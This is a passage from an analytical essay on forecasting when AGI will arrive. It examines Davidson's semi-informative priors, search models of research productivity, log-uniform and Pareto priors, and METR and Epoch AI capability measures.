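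At 4.3% growth, cumulative effort doubles about every 16.5 years. A doubling should therefore have the same chance as 16.5 years at 1 in 300 a year:

- If the yearly chance were known to be exactly 1 in 300, the total would be 1 − (299/300)^16.5, or 5.4%.
- Because the chance is unknown, each year without AGI lowers the estimate slightly, and the total is 16.5 / (299 + 16.5), or 5.2%.

Davidson's figure of about 6% appears in a footnote to a table of very long-run probabilities. In Open Philanthropy's edition, he warns that he simplified the calculation behind the table and that its numbers may be off by a few percentage points. The lower figure of 5.2% agrees better with his main results. At 11% growth, it gives an 8.0% chance of AGI by 2036, close to the 7.9% he publishes, while 6% gives a little under 9%. The gap between 5% and 6% is tiny compared with his tenfold range for the yearly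 chance.

The choice of a 4.3% growth rate matters more. Fields differ widely, and Davidson says that any single rate is somewhat arbitrary. He suspects that smaller fields grow faster than the large ones that dominate total US research. He also tries 8.6%, the high end of the growth rates that Bloom and colleagues found for individual fields. Cumulative effort then doubles every 8.4 years, so past fields would have needed more doublings to achieve what they did, and each doubling would have been worth less. The chance per doubling drops to about 2.7%, and his central estimate for 2036 falls from 7.9% to 5.1%.

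The conversion also brings back a version of the problem that the algebra had removed, because it assumes that a doubling of research is worth the same in AI as in the comparison fields. Suppose AI technology responds to research as transistor density does, with m at 5, while the comparison fields are more like the US economy, with m at 0.4. A doubling of research would then multiply the level of technology by 32 in AI and raise it by about a third in the comparison fields. If a given percentage rise in technology is equally promising in both, the chance per doubling for AI should be far higher than 5%. Davidson cannot correct for this without a measurement of φ for AI.

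### Updating on failure

Davidson's rule for lowering the estimate extends one that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Someone who has seen the sun rise N times, and knows nothing else about it, should put that chance at (N + 1)/(N + 2), as though they had already seen one success and one failure before starting to count. Applied to the 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

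Davidson rejects that answer because the same rule implies that the founders of the field should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. Counting in months would make the ten-year figure 99%. He keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose the starting chance, 1/N. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

1 / (N + n/v)

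The number v, which Davidson calls "virtual successes", determines how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Suppose the starting chance is 1 in 100 and 50 failures follow. The estimate falls to 1 in 600 if v is 0.1, but only to 1 in 105 if v is 10. Davidson finds both results unreasonable and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. With v at 1, the estimate falls to 1 in 150.

When v is 1, the chance of success during the next block of trials can be calculated directly as the number of new trials divided by the sum of N − 1, the failed trials and the new trials. If each calendar year is a trial, the chance for 2020 to 2036 is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. If researcher-years grow at 11% a year, each year contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as a year in a field growing at 4.3%. The 64 failed years then count as 159 trials and the 16 new ones as 40, so the chance is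 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

These are the 2021 estimates of 4% and 8%. His range for the researcher-year version was 2% to 15%, and setting v to 0.5 lowers its central estimate to about 6%. His overall central estimate, an average over several ways of counting trials, was also 8%. He calculated that it would fall to 4.6% for someone who knew only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. For a forecast made in 2026, the direct evidence about AI systems that he excluded probably matters much more than this adjustment.

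The rule also has odd consequences in the very long run. Davidson considers a case where AI research grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and the number of researchers then stays constant. In that case, the chance that AGI takes more than 150 years of effort is 67%, and the chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years is still 41%. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so more than a million years of further work contains only about sixteen doublings. Davidson welcomes the long tail as properly humble about the problem. Readers who think a million years of work would almost certainly settle the matter have a reason to doubt the rule for the distant future, though this matters little for the next few decades.

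### Three ways of counting research

People who agree that AI research is a series of trials can still disagree about what counts as a trial. Davidson compares three definitions based on researchers. In the table, the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage rate.

| One trial is | Diminishing returns apply | Trials per year |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher-year | nowhere | grow as fast as the workforce |
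| A 1% increase in the number of researchers within a calendar year | among people working in the same year | rise by a constant amount each year |
| A 1% increase in cumulative effort | within years and between years | stay constant |

Counting single researcher-years matches Jones's equation if φ is exactly 1. Step 2 of the derivation then gives a logarithm, and every researcher-year raises A by the same percentage. Davidson objects that nothing in the data singles out a φ of exactly 1. He also objects that, with a growing workforce, this count concentrates probability around a particular time, such as fifty years after the start, which seems too specific for someone who knows so little. His last objection is that continued failure doesn't make the forecasts more pessimistic. If effort grows by 11% a year, each new year adds about a tenth to all the research done before, so the forecaster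 ends up giving the next year a chance of about 10%, whether research has failed for a century or a thousand years.

The inherited-technology example weakens the objection about exactness, because it shows that a φ somewhat below 1 can keep the chance per researcher-year nearly constant for a long time if the field starts with a large stock of knowledge from elsewhere. The objection about the thousand years of failure still holds, because a φ below 1 eventually brings back the constant chance per doubling.

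Counting researcher-years doesn't always make AGI look closer. If a forecaster fixes the chance of success over the first hundred years, this method puts very little of that chance in the early decades, when few people worked on the problem, and most of it near the end.

Davidson thinks the second definition, which counts percentage increases in each year's workforce, gives plausible forecasts, but he can't connect it to Jones's equation in any simple way. Under this definition, the number of trials also doesn't depend on how much research came before, so a field with a thousand researchers has the same number of trials this year whether it is two years old or two hundred.

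Davidson's preferred definition, a 1% increase in cumulative effort, is the one that the derivation supports. Its drawback is that it ignores any benefit from spreading research over time, so a year of intense work counts as much as a decade of slower work with the same total. None of the three definitions allows for the possibility that people join a field because it is going well. Davidson acknowledges that the recent growth in the number of AI researchers is itself evidence of impressive progress, and that his models treat it only as more attempts.

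## Does slower incremental progress imply a constant chance per doubling?

No, research productivity can fall in a field while the chance of one particular breakthrough rises with every doubling of effort. This happens in search models, which economists use to explain why progress gets harder. In these models, researchers try one idea after another, and the quality of each idea is random.

### Records become rarer

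*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) bases its model on sugarcane breeding. A breeder grows seedlings from crossed plants, tests them and propagates the best. The model treats each seedling's yield as a random draw from a distribution of possible yields, some more common than others. A new variety is useful only if it yields more than the one already in the fields, and this becomes less likely as the existing variety improves.

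The breeding station in Barbados went through this cycle twice. Its breeders first crossed plants at random and released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 they also began choosing parent plants for particular traits, which gave them a better distribution to draw from. The first five successes under the new method took 1,800 seedlings each, and the next nine took 2,700 each. Over the same decade, breeders who kept using the old method tested 13,000 seedlings per success.

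Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) applied this kind of model to the whole economy to explain why research employment in the United States had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In the model, an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. An earlier version of the work, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), shows how quickly ideas that beat all earlier ones become rare. The hundredth idea has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance, because each of the first thousand ideas is equally likely to be the best, whatever the distribution of idea quality. Researchers should expect to have set about 7.5 records after 1,000 ideas and only about 14.4 after a million.

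But each *doubling* of the number of ideas has the same chance of producing a record. The best of the first 2,000 ideas is as likely to be in the second thousand as in the first, so the chance of a new record between the 1,000th idea and the 2,000th is one in two. The same is true of every later doubling.

Search models also lead to the equation at the centre of Davidson's derivation, A = kR^m, in which the level of technology rises as a fixed power of cumulative effort. Jones (2022) shows why in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. Suppose ideas follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of rare but very good draws, so the chance that a draw exceeds some quality x is x^(−β), where β is a constant. The best of K draws then grows in proportion to K^(1/β). If every researcher-year produces one draw, K is cumulative effort and m is 1/β. Bloom and colleagues estimate this β, the steepness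 of diminishing returns, at about 0.2 for transistors per chip and about 3 for the US economy. A search model with a Pareto distribution can therefore reproduce the long-run decline in research productivity in any field with a positive β.

### A fixed threshold does not recede

Suppose a threshold event happens as soon as somebody draws an idea above a fixed quality, and one idea in 10,000 is that good. Every draw then has a 1 in 10,000 chance, whether it is the first or the millionth. Kortum uses the same fact to work out how long a patent stays valuable. The chance that a new idea will displace a patent depends on how good the patented technique is, not on how many ideas have already failed to beat it.

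The chance that 1,000 draws all fail is 0.9999^1,000, or 90.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. The next doubling contains 2,000 draws and the one after it 4,000.

| Total draws | Chance that one draw sets a record, at the start | Chance of a record during the doubling | Chance that one draw passes the threshold | Chance of passing the threshold during the doubling, if nobody has yet |
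|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 18% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 33% |

The chance of passing the threshold over the three doublings is 50%. A forecaster who knew that the first doubling had a 9.5% chance and assumed the same for the other two would have estimated 26%.

Records and the threshold behave differently because a record has to beat the current best, which keeps improving, while the threshold stays fixed. Economists' measures of research productivity track the current best. Proving a conjecture or building the first AGI looks more like reaching a fixed threshold, because the first AGI doesn't have to beat an earlier one.

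The steepness of diminishing returns doesn't affect the chance of crossing the threshold either. If one idea in 10,000 exceeds the threshold and β is 1, the threshold is a quality of 10,000, and the best of the first 1,000 ideas will typically have a quality of around 1,000. If β is 0.2, as for chips, the threshold is 10^20 and the best idea so far is around 10^15. Researchers would appear to be ten times short of the goal in the first field and 100,000 times short in the second, but their next idea has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching it in both.

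This example assumes that the forecaster knows how rare a good enough idea is. A forecaster who doesn't know whether one idea in ten thousand or one in ten billion is good enough should become more pessimistic as ideas fail, and their estimates may come much closer to a constant chance per doubling. But that would be because of their uncertainty, not because research productivity is falling.

The researchers in Kortum's model also learn nothing from their failures. He says he left out such spillovers to keep the model simple, not because he thinks they are unimportant. Real AI researchers obviously do learn from failures, but the model doesn't have to be realistic in every respect to show that research productivity can fall without a constant chance per doubling. Anyone who infers a constant chance from falling productivity has to identify a feature of AI research, missing from the model,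 that would make the chance constant.

### Combining ideas

The chance can also rise much more abruptly than in Kortum's model. Jones considers researchers who combine existing ideas, as Gutenberg did with movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. If they have N ingredients and can include or leave out each one, there are 2^N possible recipes, most of them useless.

Jones draws the quality of each recipe from a distribution with a thin tail, in which very good draws are much rarer than under a Pareto distribution. If that distribution is exponential, for example, the best of K draws grows only with the logarithm of K. But each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If each ingredient takes the same amount of research to add, technology rises in proportion to cumulative effort. This means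 that m is 1 and φ is 0, and research productivity falls as the field advances.

Suppose one recipe in a million would pass the threshold. Going from 5 ingredients to 10 adds 992 recipes and has a 0.1% chance of success. Going from 10 to 20 adds about a million recipes and has a 65% chance. Going from 20 to 40 adds more than a trillion, and success is practically certain. A Pareto distribution with a β of 1 also makes m equal to 1, so an economist who measured only research productivity couldn't distinguish it from the recipe model, even though the two imply very different chances of a breakthrough.

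The two models predict different numbers of improvements. With a Pareto distribution, each record is on average a constant percentage better than the last, so steady growth needs only a steady flow of valuable new ideas. Jones's records bring smaller improvements, so steady growth needs more and more of them. He finds that the numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications per year have risen substantially, which favours his version. Kortum's flat patent series covers only inventions first patented in the United States, and he notes that a count of all patents granted there would have risen. This evidence concerns whole economies, so it gives little indication of which model would suit AI research.

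### One technology curve, several forecasts

Davidson's linking assumption is that equal *percentage* rises in A have equal chances of producing AGI. The same gap appears, without any assumption about random draws, if we keep A = kR^m but assume instead that equal *absolute* rises have equal chances.

Set both R and A to 1 today, and suppose that the next doubling of cumulative effort has a 5% chance of producing AGI. If equal absolute rises count equally, the chances for the following doublings come from these steps:

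1. The next doubling takes A from 1 to 2^m, a rise of 2^m − 1.
2. The doubling after that takes A from 2^m to 4^m. This rise is 2^m times as large as the one before, so the chance that it passes without AGI is 0.95^(2^m).
3. The third doubling raises A by 4^m times as much as the first, so the chance that it passes without AGI is 0.95^(4^m).
4. Multiplying the three together gives the chance of AGI within three doublings as 1 − 0.95^(1 + 2^m + 4^m).

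With m equal to 1, the exponent is 1 + 2 + 4, or 7, and the chance is 30%.

| Linking assumption | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage rises in A, any m | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Equal absolute rises, m = 1/3 (roughly the US economy) | 5% | 6% | 8% | 18% |
| Equal absolute rises, m = 1 | 5% | 10% | 19% | 30% |
| Equal absolute rises, m = 5 (transistors per chip) | 5% | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

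The two assumptions start from the same technology curve and agree about the next doubling, so measuring research productivity can't show which is right. With m at 5, the forecast depends entirely on which assumption is used. With m at 1/3, A rises by only about a quarter per doubling, so the two forecasts are close at first, but the gap widens with time. After ten doublings, the chance of AGI is 83% if equal absolute rises in A count equally and 40% if equal percentage rises do.

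The choice therefore matters most when diminishing returns are gentle. When they are steep, the two assumptions differ less, because A grows so slowly that a given percentage rise is almost the same absolute size today as a few doublings later.

In an appendix, Davidson relates the assumption that equal absolute rises in A have equal chances of success to another of his assumptions, that every researcher-year has the same chance. The two match only when φ is 0, which makes m equal to 1. Otherwise, the amount one researcher-year adds to A changes as the field grows. After cumulative effort doubles, a researcher-year adds 16 times as much as before if m is 5, but only 63% as much if m is 1/3. To get equal chances per researcher-year, a forecaster would have to assume equal chances for equal rises in A^(1/m), which is the fifth root of the number of transistors for chips and the cube of total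 factor productivity for the US economy.

Those scales are correct if research works like random search with a Pareto distribution and the threshold is fixed, because every idea then has the same chance of passing the threshold.

### What is the level of AI technology measured in?

A 1% rise in A has no definite meaning without a unit, and AI has no natural one. Even for the same chips and the same research, a forecast based on equal absolute rises depends on how engineers count transistors. If they count over the whole area of a chip, m is 5, and a 5% chance for the first doubling implies an 81% chance for the second. If they count along one edge, m is 2.5, and the same 5% implies only a 25% chance for the second.

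Equal percentage rises avoid this problem only when the scales are powers of one another, and not all existing measures of AI are related in that way.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, measures AI systems by their time horizon. The researchers timed human experts on a set of tasks, then estimated the length of task that each AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models in early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The time horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024.

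The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI set the scale so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

Suppose that correspondence holds and the time horizon doubles three times, from 50 minutes to 400, while the index rises by 15 points. Suppose also that the first doubling has a 5% chance of producing AGI.

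| Assumption | First doubling of the time horizon | Second | Third | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances per index point | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Equal chances per percentage rise in the time horizon | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| Equal chances per extra minute of the time horizon | 5% | 10% | 19% | 30% |

An equal absolute rise on the index corresponds to an equal percentage rise in the time horizon. A forecaster who treats equal absolute rises as the neutral assumption will therefore predict 14% with one measure and 30% with the other, for the same systems over the same period. Assuming equal percentage rises doesn't solve the problem, because the percentages depend on the scores Epoch AI chose for its scale. Going from 150 to 155 on the index is a rise of 3.3%, but if Epoch AI had given GPT-5 a score of 50 instead of 150, the same improvement would have been a rise of 10%. Epoch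 AI warns that absolute values on the index are "meaningless by themselves" and that only comparisons between models are informative.

Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. The chance of AGI is one of them, and nobody has shown whether it scales with points, minutes or something else.

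Kortum mentions the mathematical version of this problem in a footnote. With an exponential distribution, the average improvement from one record to the next is a constant number of units. With a Pareto distribution, it is a constant percentage. If the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution, its logarithm follows an exponential one, so the same ideas show average improvements of equal percentages on the original scale and equal steps on the logarithmic scale. The chance of passing a fixed threshold is the same on both scales, because changing the scale doesn't change which ideas are good enough.

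### Davidson's reasons for choosing percentages

Davidson defends using percentages partly because he is uncertain how far AI technology must rise, a reason unrelated to falling research productivity. He points out that using equal absolute rises instead would spread his belief over far fewer orders of magnitude.

His other reason, that impressive breakthroughs have not become more frequent per 1% of progress, has a more basic difficulty than thin evidence. The same pattern would appear in Kortum's model, where the linking assumption is false for a known threshold. Take a β of 3, so that a 1% rise in the best technique requires about 3% more ideas:

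- After 1,000 ideas, a 1% rise takes about 30 more. These should produce 0.03 new records on average, and they have a 0.3% chance of passing a threshold that one idea in 10,000 exceeds.
- After 8,000 ideas, a 1% rise takes about 240 more. These should also produce 0.03 new records, but their chance of passing the threshold is 2.4%.

People usually call a discovery impressive when it goes well beyond what existed before, so making one is more like breaking a record than passing a fixed threshold. In this model, impressive discoveries would arrive at a steady rate per 1% of progress, as Davidson thinks they do, even as the chance of any particular discovery rose eightfold.

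A better version of his argument would assume that AGI is a typical member of a large group of possible inventions, whose difficulties are spread evenly across orders of magnitude. A steady rate of breakthroughs per 1% of progress would then be a reason to expect a steady chance of AGI. But this version also treats the threshold as unknown, and it needs evidence about how often individual breakthroughs have arrived as effort grew, which studies of crop yields and chip density don't provide.

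Davidson seems right to reject the assumption that equal absolute rises in a quantity like transistors per chip carry equal chances of success. It is hard to believe that one doubling of research has a 5% chance of success and the next has an 81% chance, purely because the numbers on the scale have become large. But this doesn't establish that equal percentage rises carry equal chances. On a third scale, such as A^(1/m), the chance of success roughly doubles from one doubling of research to the next while it is small.

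### What if AI reaches AGI gradually?

The best reply to the search-model example is that AGI may not depend on a lucky draw. AI systems might instead improve little by little until they can do virtually any cognitive task. AGI would then be a later stage of the progress researchers are already making, so evidence about how much research each further step takes would bear directly on how much research AGI requires.

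Some of the evidence on AI shows gradual progress. The METR paper describes fairly regular growth over several years. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The change of pace suggests that a new method can alter the rate of progress, but progress was gradual both before and after.

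Davidson accepts a version of this reply. He says his framework isn't useful when people can measure what fraction of the way to a goal they have come, because they can then extrapolate their rate of progress. His example is forecasting when the number of transistors on a chip will pass a given level.

The trouble is that such a forecast doesn't have a constant chance per doubling. Suppose that everyone agreed AGI would arrive when A reached eight times its present level. Cumulative effort would have to grow by a factor of 8^(1/m):

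| Output exponent m | Growth in cumulative effort needed | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 512-fold | 9 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 3 |
| 5 | 1.5-fold | 0.6 |

The chance of AGI would be zero in every doubling before the last one and 100% in that one. Uncertainty about the threshold makes this pattern less extreme but does not remove it. Suppose m is 1 and a forecaster thinks that A must rise by between 4 and 16 times, with the probability spread evenly on a log scale. The chances of AGI in the first four doublings, each assuming it has not arrived earlier, are then 0%, 0%, 50% and 100%.

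The steepness of diminishing returns cancels out of Davidson's formula, but here it determines whether AGI is nine doublings away or less than one. Economists' measurements of this steepness would therefore be more useful for forecasting if AGI arrived gradually. But the resulting forecast would be concentrated around a particular amount of effort, so the chance per doubling would be low at first and then rise steeply.

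METR's measure gives a sense of how tight the cluster could be. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI meant a time horizon of about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. That is about 200 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, or between seven and eight doublings, which would take about four and a half years at seven months each. A threshold ten times longer would add only about three doublings, or a little under two years. A faster trend would shorten both periods. Even a tenfold mistake about the threshold would matter much less than under Davidson's rule, in which the uncertainty stretches over centuries.

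Nobody knows which time horizon, if any, amounts to AGI. A system could complete long software tasks and still be unable to do some other kind of cognitive work. Epoch AI's index has no maximum score, and no point on it marks human ability in every task. Without an agreed threshold, a forecaster can measure the rate of progress but not what fraction of the distance to AGI has been covered. Davidson's framework has a different weakness, according to Epoch AI's guide, because it barely reacts to small changes in the definition of AGI. On a gradual curve, a small change in the definition would move the predicted date by a calculable amount.

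AGI might also require several large breakthroughs. If it needs two, each with an independent 5% chance per doubling of cumulative effort, the probability that both have happened is only 0.25% after one doubling and about 2% after three, compared with 14% after three if a single breakthrough were enough. So even though each breakthrough has a constant chance per doubling, the chance of AGI per doubling starts far below 5% and approaches it only after many doublings.

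Davidson examines models of this kind, with up to ten parts. He keeps the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%, so each part has to be easier than AGI as a single step. With ten parts, the chance of achieving each one in its first year rises from 1 in 300 to 1 in 17. Dividing AGI into parts in this way lowers its chance in the early decades and raises it later. By his calculations, the chance of AGI by 2036 is between one and two times his original estimate.

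The adjustment is small because the model doesn't include how many parts researchers have already achieved. After several decades, only one or two may remain under the model. Someone who knew the number could reach very different conclusions. Under Laplace's rule, with 64 years of failure on every remaining part, Davidson finds a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one part is left, 4% if two are left and 0.8% if three are left. He warns that the independence assumption behind these figures is aggressive, since it would give the same 0.8% if researchers had already achieved 997 parts out of a thousand.

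## Can ignorance of how hard AGI is justify equal chances per doubling?

Ignorance of how hard AGI is can partly justify equal chances per doubling. A forecaster who doesn't know the difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten can arrive at roughly equal chances without any data on research productivity. But there are several ways to turn that ignorance into probabilities, and they start to give different results once attempts have failed.

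### Spreading belief across orders of magnitude

In his 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt offers a test for how little a forecaster must know about D, the total effort it takes to solve a problem. For any X, the forecaster should see at most a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X. The 30% limit is adjustable.

Now draw the forecaster's beliefs on a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten has the same width. The curve can't have a tall, narrow peak, because one factor of ten would then hold more than 30% of the probability. As a simple approximation, he treats the curve as flat between x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and y, the most that could plausibly be needed. This is a log-uniform prior, and it gives:

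chance of success by the time effort reaches z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If x is 1,000 researcher-years and y is a billion, the range spans six orders of magnitude. The chance of success by 10,000 researcher-years is one in six, and by 100,000 it is one in three. The range contains just under 20 doublings, so before work starts, the chance that success comes during any given doubling is about 5%.

Giving every *researcher-year* the same chance would be a poor way to express this kind of ignorance. It would put 90% of the probability between 100 million and a billion researcher-years, which fails the 30% test badly.

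The test doesn't require a flat curve, though. A bell curve on the log scale also passes if it centres on a million researcher-years and has a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude. That curve gives the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years a chance below 1%, and the doubling from one million to two million a chance of about 9%. Cotton-Barratt expects real beliefs to have a single hump like this. In his own example, the flat version is within about a factor of two of the curve over the central range. He defends the flat version as crude but easy to work with.

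### What failure does to the odds

The 5% is the chance a forecaster should give each doubling before any research begins. After some doublings have failed, the forecaster discards the difficulties that past effort has ruled out and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. If ten doublings remain, the next one has a one-in-ten chance.

| Researcher-years without success | Doublings left | Chance for the next doubling | Same, with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible |
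|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 | 13.3 | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| 10 million | 6.6 | 15% | 11% |
| 500 million | 1 | 100% | 31% |

The chance rises because the forecaster was sure that a billion researcher-years would be enough. The last column instead starts with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible, as in Davidson's central estimate. By the last row, the failures have raised that probability to 69%.

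After the first failures, the lower limit x no longer affects the answer, which then depends mainly on y. In the earlier illustration, AI research had reached about 75,000 researcher-years by 2020. The next doubling then has a 27% chance of producing AGI if y is a million researcher-years, 7% if y is a billion, and 4% if y is a trillion. Ignorance of how hard AGI is includes ignorance of y, so the argument doesn't provide the value that most affects the result.

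### A prior with no upper limit

Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who understands essentially nothing about a problem. This person has no information about its scale, so their beliefs should keep the same shape whether they measure effort in hours or centuries of research. Only a power law has this property. After the forecaster discards the difficulties that past effort has ruled out, the result is a Pareto distribution, and:

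chance of success during the next doubling = 1 − 2^(−α)

The shape parameter α sets how much probability lies at very high difficulties. An α of 1 gives a 50% chance per doubling, and an α of about 0.074 gives 5%. Under this prior, the chance per doubling doesn't depend on past effort, so it stays the same after any number of failures. The forecaster's estimate of D grows in proportion to past effort. At 5% per doubling, the median estimate is always about 13.5 doublings away.

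Cotton-Barratt sees no way to work out α from first principles. He hopes someone could estimate it from a very broad class of problems that people have solved. He also thinks the limits of a log-uniform range may be easier to judge than α, because they are closer to how people naturally think about difficulty.

Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) with proposing the Pareto model for AGI, and says Fallenstein applied it to calendar time. In that version, AGI is as likely in the next 20 years after 20 years of failure as it is in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. Davidson finds this reasonable once a long record of failure is the main reason for doubt. But it also means that, if all earlier years have failed, AGI is as likely in the second year of research as in years 31 to 60 combined. Even before anyone tried to build AGI, people had good reason to think it would be hard,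 since ambitious research projects rarely succeed within a few years.

Davidson's own updating rule differs from the other two because it lowers the chance per doubling with each failure. The table compares the three priors under the field's actual growth of 11% a year from 1956. Each prior is set to give AGI a 25% chance in the field's first century if the field grows at 4.3% a year, as in his central estimate.

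| Prior | Chance per doubling in 1956 | Chance per doubling in 2020, after nearly ten failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, up to about 2 billion researcher-years | 4.1% | 6.8% | 16% |
| Pareto over researcher-years | 4.6% | 4.6% | 11% |
| Davidson's rule, one virtual success | 5.2% | 3.5% | 8% |

So ignorance can imply a chance per doubling that rises, stays constant or falls, depending on how the forecaster expresses it. Davidson argues that a different framework with the same starting views would change his 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, though he concedes that the argument isn't conclusive. The log-uniform prior gives slightly more than double his figure, a large difference between two priors that are both meant to express ignorance.

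### Known limits break the pattern

A log-uniform prior cannot extend forever, because there are infinitely many doublings above any starting point, and giving each the same positive probability would make the total infinite. The same is true going down, since there are infinitely many halvings between one researcher-year and zero. The forecaster therefore has to choose an upper and a lower limit, which requires some knowledge of the problem.

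More definite knowledge changes the odds further. Cotton-Barratt imagines a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work. Suppose the unknown part could take anything from 1 to a million units, with a log-uniform prior. Success is then impossible before 1,000 units and has a 50% chance of coming between 1,000 and 2,000, because half of the unknown part's range, on a log scale, lies below 1,000. Judged in advance, the next doubling has an 8% chance and the one after that 6%. The chance per doubling then settles towards 5%, so it is roughly equal only for later doublings.

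A known but slow method has the opposite effect. Suppose that 100,000 units of repetitive work would certainly solve the problem, and people are unsure whether a cleverer method would be quicker. With the same range, the one-in-six chance that the cleverer method takes more than 100,000 units becomes a one-in-six chance that solving the problem takes exactly 100,000.

Davidson considers a rough counterpart for AI, reproducing the computation that evolution used to arrive at human intelligence. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution performed about 10^41 operations. He supposes, without fully believing it, that AGI would probably exist by the time developers had used that much computation on one system. This is the only case where he uses a log-uniform prior, because he thinks uniform priors make sense only with an end-point. GPT-3,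 the largest system when he wrote, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, around 58 doublings short of that. The prior still gives a 22% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 11% from his main method of counting computation, because the amount of computation was growing so fast.

### Which quantity should be uncertain?

The arguments so far resemble the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to options when there is no reason to prefer any of them. The principle is controversial because the probabilities depend on how someone divides the options. *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on existential risk from AI, gives an example. Someone with no idea whether a safeguard would work if attempts to align AI had failed might put its chance of success at 50%. If they divide success into two equally likely kinds, and notice that one kind depends on alignment having worked, their estimate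 drops to 25%, even though they have learned nothing new about the world.

For AGI, the equivalent choice is which quantity to count as effort. AI research is 70 years old in 2026, so calendar time will have doubled by 2096. Researcher-years double about every six and a half years if they grow by 11% a year. Two forecasters who don't know how hard AGI is could therefore reach very different estimates. One who assumes a constant 5% chance per doubling of calendar time expects a 5% chance of AGI by 2096, while one who assumes 5% per doubling of researcher-years expects about 42% if the growth continues.

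Most people would count doublings of research effort rather than of calendar time, and they would be right, because research needs researchers and time alone achieves nothing. But this choice rests on a belief about how technology advances, which is supported by evidence, so even here the argument from ignorance relies on some knowledge about research.

### Equal returns across a whole field

A second essay by Cotton-Barratt makes a similar-sounding claim, but about fields with many separate problems. Under his "law of logarithmic returns", each doubling of the effort in a field brings about the same total benefit.

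Suppose a field has ten problems that take 100 researcher-years each, ten that take 1,000 and ten that take 10,000, and that all thirty are equally useful. Researchers who start with the easiest finish the first ten after 1,000 researcher-years, the next ten after 11,000 and the last ten after 111,000. Each batch brings the same benefit as the one before but takes ten times the effort.

The law needs several conditions:

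- The problems are one-off and not too similar to each other.
- Their difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- Harder problems are not consistently more or less valuable than easier ones.
- No single discovery is worth far more than the next best.

The law roughly holds whether researchers start with the easiest problems or with those that offer the most benefit for the effort. It is less accurate if they divide their effort equally among all the unsolved problems. In a simple model of equal division, Cotton-Barratt took 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under the law, going from 1,000 units of effort to 2,000 should have halved the benefit of an extra unit, but in the model the benefit fell only by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He suspects that the gap is mostly an artefact of the model running out of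 problems, whereas real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

Unlike the log-uniform prior, this law is a claim about what a field would actually produce. It also fits the economists' picture, because if each benefit is a percentage improvement in technology, equal benefits per doubling amount to the equation A = kR^m from Davidson's derivation.

But the last condition probably excludes AGI, which would presumably be worth far more than any other result in AI research. Cotton-Barratt says that a discovery like that makes a field's returns jump sharply when it arrives, and that the model of a single problem with unknown difficulty, or perhaps a hybrid of the two, may then be better. A forecaster who applies the law to AI therefore still faces an unknown D. Progress on the field's smaller problems might not bring AGI much closer either, because, as he points out in the first essay,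 one part of a problem may hold nearly all of the difficulty.

The law would be relevant to AGI only if AGI were a typical breakthrough. Davidson's argument from a steady rate of breakthroughs also depends on this assumption. Cotton-Barratt assumes an even spread of difficulties and doesn't test it.

### What the academic reviewers objected to

Before publishing, Davidson had the report reviewed by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern.

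Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, says that an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions in the abstract and introduction, and complains that in other papers "key assumptions are scattered throughout the paper". The published report is still open to this criticism, because it gives its main reason for counting percentage increases, deep uncertainty about the order of magnitude of effort, in two footnotes and a few bullet points.

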